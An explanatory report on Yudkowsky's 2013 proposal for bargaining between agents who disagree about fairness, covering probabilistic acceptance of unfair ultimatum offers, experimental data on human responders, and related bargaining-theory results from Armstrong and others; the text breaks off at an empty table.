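# Yudkowsky's proposal for bargaining between agents who disagree about what is fair

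## What did Yudkowsky propose in 2013, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for bargaining between agents who disagree about what is fair. An agent who follows the rule will accept a deal it considers unfair, provided that the other side is also worse off than under the deal the agent considers fair. The rule belongs to bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about how parties divide a gain they can only make together. Yudkowsky published it on the discussion forum LessWrong after a MIRI workshop and asked readers whether anyone had stated it before.

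The simplest model of the problem is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum, say $10, and the responder either accepts it or refuses, leaving both with nothing. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the game to represent dividing the gains from trade. Suppose the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, but there are no competing offers to settle the price. A buyer who credibly refuses to go above $5,300 is in effect offering the owner $300 of the $3,000 gain, the same share as $1 out of $10.

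This report uses four terms from game theory. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal, which in the ultimatum game is $0 each. The Pareto boundary is the set of outcomes where neither side can gain unless the other loses, so every split of the full $10 lies on it. An agent's fair point is the outcome on that boundary that the agent considers fair, and two agents may have different ones. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

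The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. One exists wherever the proposer offers exactly the least that the responder will accept, whether that is half the sum or a tenth of it (Schank and Miller 2026, *Evolution and the ultimatum game*). Game theorists usually narrow these down by reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who wants money will take $1 over nothing, and a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. People do not play this way. In the experiments that Schank and Miller summarise, proposers offered 41.5% of the sum on average, the least that responders would accept averaged 27.1%, and responders rejected 16% of offers.

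Taking $1 is better for the responder than getting nothing, but a proposer who knows that the responder will take $1 will always offer $1 and keep $9, as Samin (2024) points out in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. So the responder needs a floor, and the obvious one is its own fair point. If the responder thinks $5 is fair and refuses anything less, the proposer gains nothing by offering less. But a strict floor works only if the two agree on what is fair. If the responder holds out for $5 and the proposer sincerely believes that $4.99 is right and will not go higher, they lose the whole $10 over one cent.

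In this dilemma, the responder's policy matters only if the proposer can foresee it. Yudkowsky's later writing therefore ties the ultimatum game to logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, including in other agents' predictions of it. When agents can foresee each other's policies, each is also tempted to commit first and leave the other to adapt. Game theorists on LessWrong call this a commitment race, and it can leave the agents with incompatible commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. The group's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain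 that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, while Yudkowsky's remedy starts from what each agent thinks is fair.

### The four-round example

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two players, here called Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code. In each round, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

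Agents that can read each other's code can reach a binding deal with no court to enforce it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, shows how. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two copies of FairBot play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. That definition fits a single round with two moves, but over four rounds there are many ways to share the gains, and a bargainer needs a standard for which ones to refuse.

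If Alice and Bob defect in every round, they each get 8. This is a Nash equilibrium and their disagreement point. If they cooperate in every round, they each get 12, an outcome that is on the Pareto boundary and that Alice considers fair. Suppose she runs Bob's code and finds that he will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided she cooperates in all four. If she accepts, she will get 9 and he will get 14. If he predicts that she will refuse, he will defect in every round and both will get 8.

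Alice would get one more point by taking the deal than by refusing it. Yudkowsky thinks it is obvious that she should refuse, because Bob can also read her code. If he sees that she would settle for 9, he has every reason to offer (9, 14) and none to offer (12, 12), and so does anyone else who reads it. She would gain one point over refusing but lose the three extra points she would get from the fair deal. If Bob sees that she would refuse, he can expect 8 points from insisting on his terms and 12 from the fair deal. This argument assumes that Bob's offer depends on what he reads. If he had fixed his demand in advance and never looked at her code, Alice would lose a point by refusing.

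Yudkowsky calls an agent exploitable if it accepts less than its fair payoff while the other side gets more than its own fair payoff. The workshop participants turned this into a draft definition of rational bargaining. Given some definition of the fair outcome, a rational agent should get less than its fair payoff only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should fall below the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent also does. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail, because paying leaves the victim below the no-deal payoff and the blackmailer above it. The definition does allow the victim to refuse, even if the blackmailer then carries out a threat that is costly to both, because both end up below the no-deal payoff.

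### The deal between the fair point and no deal

So far this is the same as the strict floor and has the same weakness. Suppose Bob sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. He will see (12, 12) as Alice taking more than her fair share, and he will refuse it with the same indignation she feels about (9, 14). If both refuse to give way, they get (8, 8).

Yudkowsky noticed that the workshop's definition could be improved. Alice should still not accept (11, 13), because Bob would get 13, one more than by agreeing to (12, 12), and everyone who reads her code would learn that they could gain from a skewed idea of fairness. But she can accept (10, 11), which gives Bob one point less than (12, 12) would. He loses that point whether he holds his view of fairness honestly or as a bargaining ploy.

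Bob can run the same check. He thinks Alice was entitled to 11, and she is getting 10, so she has not benefited from her stubbornness either. Both think the deal is unfair, but neither has rewarded the other for causing the unfairness, and both get more than 8. In general, Alice can accept any deal that gives Bob less than 12, and Bob can accept any deal that gives Alice less than 11, as long as both of them do better than at the disagreement point.

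(The figures are only illustrative. In this game Alice loses three points for every two that she passes to Bob, so if she gets 11 he can get at most 12⅔, and (11, 13) is slightly more than four rounds can yield. The argument is the same with 12⅔ in place of 13.)

The deal wastes value. Compared with (12, 12), Alice loses two points and Bob one; compared with (11, 13), Alice loses one and Bob two. Either of them would have done better by giving way to the other. One way to average (10, 11) is to have 2.4 rounds of mutual cooperation, 0.2 rounds in which Alice cooperates alone and 1.4 rounds of mutual defection, which are the source of the waste. Yudkowsky accepts this loss to avoid being an agent who gives way. He had looked for solutions below the Pareto boundary because Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution on the boundary removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences.

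To reduce the waste, one reader commenting on the post proposed giving each player exactly what the other considers that player's fair share, which here means 11 for Alice and 12 for Bob. Both prefer (11, 12) to (10, 11), but Bob would then get 12 whatever he claimed about Alice. He could announce that she deserves only 9 and lose nothing, and another reader objected that an opponent with even a slight taste for hurting her would do just that. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob must get less with each step away from Alice's fair point, though how much less is not as clear. One participant argued that if a few agents in the population do accept skewed deals, everyone else's penalty must be steep enough that looking for those few is not worthwhile.

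### The descending list

In a clarification added to the post, Yudkowsky describes how an agent might apply the rule. Starting from its fair point, the agent lists outcomes that are each worse for both players than the last: (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The agent may give up more at each step than the other player. It might stop well short of the Nash equilibrium if the deals become too lopsided, and it falls back on that equilibrium as a last resort. The other player does the same from its own fair point, and the two lists should meet unless one player has a wildly skewed idea of fairness.

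Alice's list in the table is Yudkowsky's three entries plus one more step. The table also shows two possible lists for Bob, who gives up two points at each step for every one that Alice loses.

| Step | Alice's list | Bob's list if he claims (98, 102) | Bob's list if he claims (97, 103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 100) | (98, 102) | (97, 103) |
| 2 | (98, 99) | (97, 100) | (96, 101) |
| 3 | (96, 98) | (96, 98) | (95, 99) |
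| 4 | (94, 97) | (95, 96) | (94, 97) |

If Bob claims (98, 102), the lists meet at (96, 98). If he claims one point more, they meet at (94, 97), which leaves him one point worse off. This supports Yudkowsky's statement that an agent does worse against a fixed opponent when its idea of fairness favours itself more. Alice also loses two points, although she changed nothing.

Yudkowsky also holds that an agent loses by adopting a looser idea of fairness, but his argument for this is weaker. Against the honest Bob who claims (98, 102), Alice would do better to concede at once and get 98 than to hold to her list and get 96. Being lenient hurts her only in expectation, because some opponents might exploit it. How much she loses depends on how many such opponents there are and how well they can predict her, and the post contains no estimate of either.

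A later post, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), formalizes the idea. Each player specifies the set of outcomes where it does not feel exploited, and the players pick a best outcome from the overlap. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma both claim too much. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each and mutual defection 0, but each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them about 0.77, which is nearly a quarter less than they would get from full cooperation but far better than no deal.

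### What the rule takes for granted

Yudkowsky assumes that an agent already has a "magical" definition that gives the fair point, and asks what the agent should do with it. He assumes this definition rather than supplying one because there is no standard way to split utility evenly. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, so (12, 12) describes the same situation as (120, 12). He hoped that knowing how to use such a definition might help someone find it.

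An agent must not adjust its descending list to the opponent's claims in a way that rewards skewed claims. In the table, Bob loses a point by raising his claim only because Alice's list stays fixed. If she saw how far apart they were and softened her list to rescue the deal, he could profit from raising his claim.

An agent must also consider the opponent's other opportunities. Suppose a fair trade is 100 paperclips at 10 cents each, and a seller facing a stingy buyer agrees to sell only 50, at 8 cents each. The seller reduces the quantity so that the buyer gains less than they would from the fair trade, despite the lower price. But if the buyer can get the same offer next door, they end up with 100 paperclips for $8 instead of $10, and so gain by being stingy. The buyer's final position after all their trades has to be worse than under the fair deal, and a seller will often find that position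 hard to know.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 example, Alice and Bob both accept the deal outright, but people often remember the post as suggesting that agents accept unfair deals at random. Shlomi, a commenter on LessWrong, credits it with the rule that one should accept an unfair trade with a probability just low enough that the other trader would have done better to offer a fair one. The body of the post contains no such rule, and no ultimatum game. Samin correctly notes in a footnote that the post did not suggest random acceptance, though one reader's comment beneath it came close. Yudkowsky does write of "expected" payoffs, and (10, 11) does require some chance in how Alice and Bob play, since no whole number of rounds adds up to it, but they do not leave accepting the deal to chance.

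## How does randomly refusing unfair offers remove the gain from making them?

In the four-round game, Alice could answer Bob's claim to (11, 13) with a deal between her fair point and no deal, because the two could mix cooperation and defection as they liked. The responder in an ultimatum game can only accept or refuse. But the responder can set the proposer's expected payoff anywhere between the payoffs from acceptance and refusal by choosing the probability of accepting.

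This idea first came up in the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. One reader suggested that Alice accept (11, 13) with 80% probability. If she refuses, both get 8, so Bob can expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what he would get by agreeing to (12, 12). Alice can expect 10.4.

Another reader replied that Alice was still exploitable, since she did worse than her fair payoff and Bob did not. Bob neither gains nor loses by claiming 13, so even a slight chance that Alice is more lenient than she seems makes the claim worthwhile. Alice can fix this by accepting slightly less often. If she accepts with 79% probability, Bob can expect 11.95 from claiming 13, so he does better to agree to (12, 12). Alice can still expect 10.37 if he claims 13 anyway.

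Samin notes in a footnote that the 80% comment lacked this small reduction, but the suggestion to give Bob "a little less than what you consider fair" appears in a further reply in the same thread.

### The acceptance rule

Let F be the proposer's payoff under the deal that the responder considers fair, D the payoff the proposer demands, and d the proposer's disagreement payoff. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer can expect pD + (1 − p)d. The demand doesn't pay if this is less than F:

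pD + (1 − p)d < F

Subtracting d from both sides gives p(D − d) < F − d, and so

p < (F − d) / (D − d)

The responder accepts with a probability just under this limit. The top of the fraction is what the proposer would gain from the fair deal, compared with no deal, and the bottom is what the proposer is trying to gain. For Alice and Bob, the limit is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 80%. In a $10 ultimatum game where the responder thinks an even split is fair, d is $0 and F is $5, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 succeeds just under 5/6 of the time, or about 83%.

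The formula uses only the proposer's payoffs, and their scale makes no difference. Adding 100 to every payoff leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. The responder can therefore apply the rule without comparing its own utility with the proposer's, but to set F it still needs an idea of which deal is fair.

The method works with any idea of fairness, including a greedy one. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derived the same limit for an even split and pointed out that a responder could set acceptance probabilities this way to push for almost any division. A responder who thinks the proposer deserves only $1 would set F at $1 and accept an even split less than 20% of the time. A proposer who knew this and cared only about money would offer $9.

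Yudkowsky therefore gives the proposer a matching rule. If the responder refuses anything below $9 and the proposer thinks $5 is fair, the proposer can offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, just under 5/9. In one version, the proposer offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder refuses the $1, so it can expect $4.50, less than the $5 it would have got by accepting even splits. The proposer can expect only 50 cents, but no responder gains by demanding more than the proposer thinks is fair.

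### Arbital and planecrash

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, which he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, has a formula for the responder. He offers it as an informal suggestion, since nobody had derived a solution from logical decision theory itself. As Yudkowsky sets it out, the responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts an offer of q dollars below that with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

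When the proposer offers q dollars out of $10, the proposer keeps 10 − q, so the fraction 5/(10 − q) is F/D, the proposer's fair share divided by what the proposer would keep. The exponent puts the probability of acceptance just below that fraction. With an exponent of 1, the proposer could expect exactly $5 from any offer up to $5. With 1.01, the proposer can expect $4.99 from offering $4 and $4.97 from offering $1. (Yudkowsky gives $4.98 for the $4 offer because he rounds the probability to 83% first.) A larger exponent makes the proposer's expected gain fall faster as the offer gets smaller.

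In Yudkowsky's online story planecrash, a group of children learn the rule by dividing 12 jellychips. A child who is offered five chips while the other keeps seven should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. If the other child keeps eight, the probability should be a little further below 6/8. In the passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces, the children learn that a refusal should remove the gain from an unfair offer, not retaliate by trying to destroy everything the other child stood to get, because the offer might be an honest mistake.

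The children then play a game in which one partner sometimes has to work harder than the other, so they really do disagree about what is fair. Over time they refuse fewer offers because their ideas of fairness converge. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because if a responder moves its fair point towards people who keep making low offers, those people benefit from making them. A reader of Samin's post asked about this, and Samin answered that convergence suits children who are still learning how much effort things take. He thought that grown-ups dealing with aliens probably shouldn't adjust. But if they don't, they will keep losing value to refused offers however often they play.

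### The cost of an honest disagreement

Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks that $6 of the $10 is a fair share for the proposer, and the responder thinks that $5 is. The responder accepts the $4 offer just under 5/6 of the time. On average, the proposer gets about $5 and the responder about $3.33, so together they lose about $1.67. If the responder refused every offer below $5, they would lose all $10. If they disagree by only one cent, the responder refuses about once in 500 times and the average loss is about two cents.

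The more two agents disagree about what is fair, the more they lose on average. In a discussion below *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, two people each demand $60 of a $100 sum. The responder thinks the proposer is entitled to only $40, so the responder accepts the proposer's demand for $60 with a probability just under 40/60. On average, the proposer gets about $40, the responder gets about $26.67, and about a third of the money is lost.

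The responder bears most of this cost. In the $6 example, the proposer can expect almost as much as an even split would have given, while the responder can expect $1.67 less than its fair share and 67 cents less than if it took the $4. The imbalance grows with larger demands. Under Yudkowsky's formula, a proposer who offers $1 instead of $5 loses three cents in expectation, while the responder's expected payoff drops from $5 to 55 cents. A three-cent loss won't do much to deter a proposer who is slightly spiteful or slightly mistaken about the responder.

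A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that random acceptance gets no higher offer from a rational proposer than a fixed minimum would, and that it lets an overoptimistic proposer gamble on a low offer being accepted. This is right. A proposer who knows the responder's policy and can do the arithmetic will offer $5 in either case. Random acceptance is better only when the two sides disagree about what is fair or the proposer makes a mistake, because the responder then still has a chance of getting something.

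### How people treat unfair offers

People refuse low offers far more often than the rule requires. The table compares acceptance rates under the rule with the human rates that Yudkowsky cites. The proposer's expected gains under the rule are calculated with Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's expected gain | Acceptance by people | Proposer's expected gain |
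|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | just under 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | just under 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | just under 63% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | just under 56% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

Yudkowsky attributes the human figures only to "one paper", but they match the second experiment in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno showed 306 undergraduates 20 offers each from a $10 pot, four at every whole-dollar value from $5 down to $1, and told them that a randomly chosen few would receive real money based on their decisions. The students accepted 96% of the even splits, so a proposer could expect $4.80 from a fair offer. For each dollar cut from that offer, the proposer's expected gain fell by an average of 75 cents, compared with less than a cent under Yudkowsky's formula.

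In Yudkowsky's reading, people give the proposer about as much, in expectation, as the proposer tried to give them. This fits the $3 and $2 offers well and the other two less well. He calls the pattern more vengeful than his own proposal.

The exact acceptance rates depend a lot on how the experimenters run the game. In their first experiment, Calvillo and Burgeno made 184 students a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted, twice the rate for the same offer when it was one of 20. Rates also vary between samples. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people accepted 45% of offers of three-tenths of the sum, 17% of offers of two-tenths and 11% of offers of one-tenth. In *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia*, where the experimenters also varied which player had contributed more, the rates were 58%, 38% and 27%. But proposers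 in both of these samples still earned the most on average by offering an even split, and even the 54% in Calvillo and Burgeno's experiment is below the rule's limit for a $2 offer.

Calvillo and Burgeno also gave their students a test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and the students with high scores were the one exception. As Yudkowsky reads their graph, these students accepted 92% of $4 offers. A proposer facing them could expect $5.52 from offering $4 and only $4.95 from offering $5, so they were exploitable by the rule's standard.

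The students don't seem to have been choosing at random, either. Their individual acceptance rates for the $3 offers had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. It would have been about 25 points if every student had accepted each of the four $3 offers with a 45% chance, and about 50 if every student had accepted either all four or none. So most students probably had a nearly fixed minimum, which varied from person to person. This makes no difference to a proposer who meets a stranger, because a stranger whose minimum is unknown also accepts a given offer with some probability.

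People may have a good reason to be harsher than the rule. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, just inside the limit, so a proposer who keeps $7 can expect $4.90 from them. Suppose also that some responders are more lenient. These "doves", as Yudkowsky calls them, accept the same offer 90% of the time, so the proposer can expect $6.30. A proposer who can't tell the two groups apart gains an average of ten cents by making a fair offer to an ordinary responder and loses an average of $1.30 by making one to a dove. Once more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, offering everyone $3 earns the proposer more than offering everyone a fair split. If ordinary responders accepted only 45% of the time, as the students did, doves would have to make up about 59% of the population before the low offer earned more. But the harsher policy costs the responder more whenever a proposer sincerely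 thinks $3 is fair.

Yudkowsky suggests that people behave rather like agents who know that others are predicting them. He cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in which responders accepted $2 far more often when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. Someone who simply disliked unequal outcomes would refuse in both cases. Someone whose refusals serve to discourage low offers has no reason to refuse an offer that the proposer could not have improved.

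Evolution could also produce refusals without any such reasoning. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues simulated 100 agents who each had a fixed offer and a fixed minimum demand. The agents had no reputations and could not predict one another. More successful strategies tended to spread, but chance also played a large part in which ones did. When selection was not too strong, the agents ended up demanding well above zero and offering more than they demanded, and for some settings the averages fell within the range found in experiments with people. People's refusal of low offers is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation, and the experiment with the capped offers is better evidence.

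### When the proposer can make another offer

In an ultimatum game a refusal ends the game, but in most real bargaining the proposer can come back with a better offer. Suppose a proposer asks for $9 and, if refused, offers an even split. A responder who judges each offer separately will accept the first with a probability just under 5/9 and the second for certain. The proposer can then expect 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.20, and the responder can expect about $2.80. If the proposer instead comes down a dollar at a time from $9 to $5, the proposer's expected share rises to about $8.30.

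The responder's mistake is to set d, the proposer's disagreement payoff, at $0, when a proposer whose offer is refused can count on $5. With d at $5, the limit is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0, so the responder should never accept the opening offer.

In the discussion of his post, Samin suggested two repairs for cases where the other side tends to improve its offers after a refusal. The responder can always reject the first offer, explain its policy, and make clear that it will hear only one more. Or it can reject every early offer and make counteroffers that favour itself until the other side reaches its best offer, and only then decide at random. Both repairs fit this calculation because the random decision applies to a final offer, so refusing it leaves the proposer with nothing.

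The reader who had raised the problem was not convinced. A buyer whose offer fails might try elsewhere, find the alternatives worse than expected, and come back in good faith with a better price. Either side might also learn more about what the goods are worth. A responder who refuses to reopen bargaining loses these trades, but if it agrees, it can't tell an honest change of mind from a tactic.

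The responder could try to compromise by estimating how often proposers come back. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the proposer will return with an even split, d is $2.50 and the limit for a $9 demand is about 38%. But a proposer who always intended to come back can still expect about $6.50. Neither Samin nor the reader found a policy that allows honest renegotiation without also rewarding this proposer.

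### When the other side's payoffs are unknown

The rule requires the responder to know what the proposer would get from the demand, from the fair deal and from no deal. This is easy in a laboratory game with a known sum of money, but a real bargainer often has to guess. Samin advises never giving in to a threat from an agent whose payoffs are completely unknown. With partial information, the responder can give in with a probability low enough to be certain that doing so doesn't reward the threat.

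In practice this means assuming the least favourable case that the evidence allows. Suppose a buyer offers $6,000 for the used car, which its owner values at $5,000. The owner thinks an even split of the gain is fair, but doesn't know whether the car is worth $7,000 or $9,000 to this buyer. If it is worth $7,000, then $6,000 is the fair price and the owner should accept. If it is worth $9,000, the buyer stands to gain $3,000 where $2,000 would be fair, and the owner should accept just under two-thirds of the time. To be sure of removing the gain from an unfair offer, the owner has to use the lower acceptance rate in both cases, and so turns away just over a third of the buyers whose offer was fair.

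In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of a risk analytics team describes using a version of the rule at his year-end pay review, without calculating the employer's payoffs. He told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with 90% probability after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die, and stayed. One reader warned that in most other jobs he would lose his colleagues' trust by doing this. He did not let his boss watch the roll, because a bad result would have given the company early notice that he was looking for another job, so his boss had to trust his report of the result. He had offered a cryptographic way to check it, but the company didn't think it was necessary.

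## How does the proposal relate to bargaining theory?

The acceptance rule is consistent with standard game theory, but only under its weaker notion of equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium. In a $10 ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers $5, and the responder plans to always accept $5 and to accept $4 about 83% of the time, as the rule prescribes. The proposer can't gain by offering $4, because that earns $4.99 on average instead of $5. The responder can't gain by changing the plan either, because the proposer offers $5 and the responder never has to act on the plan for lower offers. So the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

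Subgame perfection, a stricter standard that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules this equilibrium out. It requires each player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Once the proposer has offered $4, refusing it 17% of the time costs the responder 67 cents on average and gains nothing. *Subgame Perfect Application*, from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, explains that in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the responder accepts every positive offer and can either accept or refuse an offer of zero. By this standard the responder's plan is an empty threat, and the proposer should ignore it.

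Logical decision theory disagrees with the standard analysis about what the responder is choosing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* traces the standard analysis to causal decision theory, which tells an agent to weigh the physical consequences of its act. Once the proposer has offered $4, nothing the responder does can change the offer. But the proposer chose that offer by predicting what the responder's decision procedure would do. A responder whose procedure always takes $4 will be offered $4, while one whose procedure refuses $4 often enough will be offered $5. In the updateless versions of the theory, the responder follows the better policy even after seeing a low offer.

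Arbital defends this way of choosing with a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveller dying in the desert meets a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies and wants $1,000 on arrival in town. The traveller gains nothing by paying once in town, so a causal decision theorist wouldn't pay. The driver would foresee this and leave a causal decision theorist to die, but would rescue a logical decision theorist, who would pay.

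An economist could reply that the traveller simply has a reason to make a binding commitment beforehand. Arbital answers that an agent who needs such commitments works against itself, because it would pay $10 for a guard to hold it to a choice and later pay another $10 to send the guard away.

Logical decision theory provides a good defence of refusing low offers, but the acceptance rule doesn't follow from it. Against a causal decision theorist who can predict the responder, a logical decision theorist would do best to refuse everything below $9, and Yudkowsky expects that it would. Nobody has derived a solution for two logical decision theorists. Under the theory's formula, as Arbital gives it, an agent would even surrender to a blackmailer clever enough to punish every other policy, which Arbital describes as an open problem. So a responder can hold out for a fair share under the theory,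 but the theory doesn't establish that the fair share is $5.

### Was the idea already known?

Yudkowsky asked how his proposal relates to bargaining theory in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Someone had suggested that the economist Thomas Schelling might have had the same idea, but hadn't named a chapter, and no commenter supplied one. One commenter compared the proposal to zero-determinant strategies, which let a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortionate player can choose this relationship so that the opponent does best by always cooperating but still gets less than the extortionate player. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of these strategies and was asking about his own solution.

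Arbital later claimed originality, "so far as we know", for one part of the idea, that a one-shot market can have a continuous, stable equilibrium around a price that people recognise as fair. In *Ultimatum Game*, though, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised if a similar analysis already existed in the large literature on the game. Refusals that support an even split are not new, since every split is a Nash equilibrium. If anything is new, it is the sliding scale of refusals, set so that the other side always loses a little by asking for more.

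### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Bargaining theorists have also tried to say which outcome is fair, usually by listing properties a fair outcome should have and finding the rule that satisfies them. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get with no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained without leaving the other worse off than with no deal.

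In the four-round game from Yudkowsky's post, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give (12, 12). They can differ when one player could gain more than the other. If Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and Bob has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could gain, which is $10 for Alice and $5 for Bob, so she gets $6.67 and he gets $3.33.

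Neither result changes if someone multiplies a player's utilities by ten, so either solution could serve as the "magical" definition of fairness that Yudkowsky assumed. One commenter on his post proposed the Nash product and called it the only reasonable function that doesn't depend on scale, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't either. If Alice thinks one solution is fair and Bob thinks the other is, they honestly disagree over $1.67, and Yudkowsky's rule is meant for such disagreements.

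### Why Yudkowsky left the Pareto boundary

Both solutions take the players' preferences as given, and a player can lie about them. Stuart Armstrong had already shown that any bargaining solution on the Pareto boundary rewards lying in at least some situations. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, then showed that a player who knows everyone's preferences can make either solution pick any outcome that both players prefer to the disagreement point. The player does this by claiming that every other such outcome is worse for it than no deal.

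For example, suppose Alice and Bob must choose between three projects worth (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) to them, and each gets nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution picks (5, 5). But if Bob claims that the first two projects would each leave him 20 points worse off than no deal, the third is the only one that both players seem to want, so the Nash solution picks it.

Bob must exaggerate enough to get the outcome he wants. The Nash solution can also pick lotteries, and if he had claimed to lose only one point from each of the first two projects, it would have picked one that gave Alice her favourite about 28% of the time. To get the outcome he wants from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he must also adjust his other claims so that this outcome looks equitable.

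An honest player facing such a liar may end up barely above the disagreement point and still believe the deal was fair. If both players lie this way, they usually get no deal. Alice would reject everything but (8, 2), and Bob would reject everything but (2, 8).

Yudkowsky saw lying about preferences as analogous to lying about what is fair. On the Pareto boundary, one player's loss is the other's gain, so if Bob's claim leaves Alice worse off, it benefits him. Below the boundary both can lose, which makes it possible to penalise a skewed claim. Yudkowsky wanted outcomes to stay as close to the boundary as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

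But leaving the boundary doesn't stop people from lying about their preferences. In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong considers any bargaining solution that depends only on the disagreement point and the two players' utilities. If Bob knows Alice's true preferences and she is honest, he can work out which outcome each preference he might claim would produce, then claim the one that leads to the outcome he likes best. The proof doesn't assume that the outcome is on the boundary.

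If a random draw decides which player dictates the outcome, neither player gains by lying about what it wants. Armstrong thought that only variants of this method, called random dictatorship, were proof against lying, and noted that they give up much of the gain from trade. Methods that limit the choice to two outcomes can also be proof against lying, according to a more general theorem.

The acceptance rule protects the responder from skewed claims about fairness, but not from false claims about preferences. If a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, an even split means a price of $6,500. A buyer who openly says that he deserves $2,000 of the $3,000 gain will offer $6,000. The owner accepts just under 75% of the time, so the buyer's expected gain is slightly less than the $1,500 he would get from a fair offer. But if the buyer convinces the owner that he values the car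 at only $7,000, the same $6,000 looks like an even split. The owner then accepts for certain, and the buyer gains $2,000.

The owner therefore needs to know what the car is worth to the buyer and what the buyer will do if the sale falls through, not just what the buyer claims. Armstrong suggests learning the other side's true preferences from its code, history or reactions, or hiding one's own so that a liar doesn't know which lie to tell. Dealing with many people at once also helps, because it is harder to find one lie that exploits them all. A reader added that sellers often post a price without asking what the buyer wants.

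An agent could gain an advantage by rewriting its own preferences before bargaining, or by sending a successor with more convenient ones. Reading the agent's code may not be enough to prevent this. To remove the advantage, the other side would have to bargain as though the agent still had its original preferences, which requires knowing its history as well.

### Armstrong's rival proposal

Armstrong suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that each player should get what the other thinks it deserves, which gives (11, 12) instead of (10, 11). He argued that the players can't do better than this if neither may get more than the other thinks it deserves.

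The reader who objected that this gives Bob no reason to be generous to Alice imagined agents he called pirates. A pirate cares first about its own payoff and, between outcomes that are equally good for it, chooses the one that is worst for the other player, so it would say that Alice deserves as little as possible. Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a tiny penalty stops the pirate from saying this. The reader admitted that the penalty is a kind of blackmail, but he thought it acceptable because the other player loses nothing by complying.

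Other readers noticed that Armstrong's proposal is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. Let k be the number of points the other player must lose for every point that a player falls short of its own claim. Alice claims (12, 12), so she insists that

Bob's payoff ≤ 12 − k × (12 − Alice's payoff)

Bob claims (11, 13), so he insists that

Alice's payoff ≤ 11 − k × (13 − Bob's payoff)

At the best outcome that satisfies both conditions, each player gets 1/(1 − k) points less than it claims. The table shows this outcome for four penalties, and what happens if Bob raises his claim by a point, to (10, 14).

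| Penalty k | Outcome (Alice, Bob) | Bob's loss from claiming a point more | Alice's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
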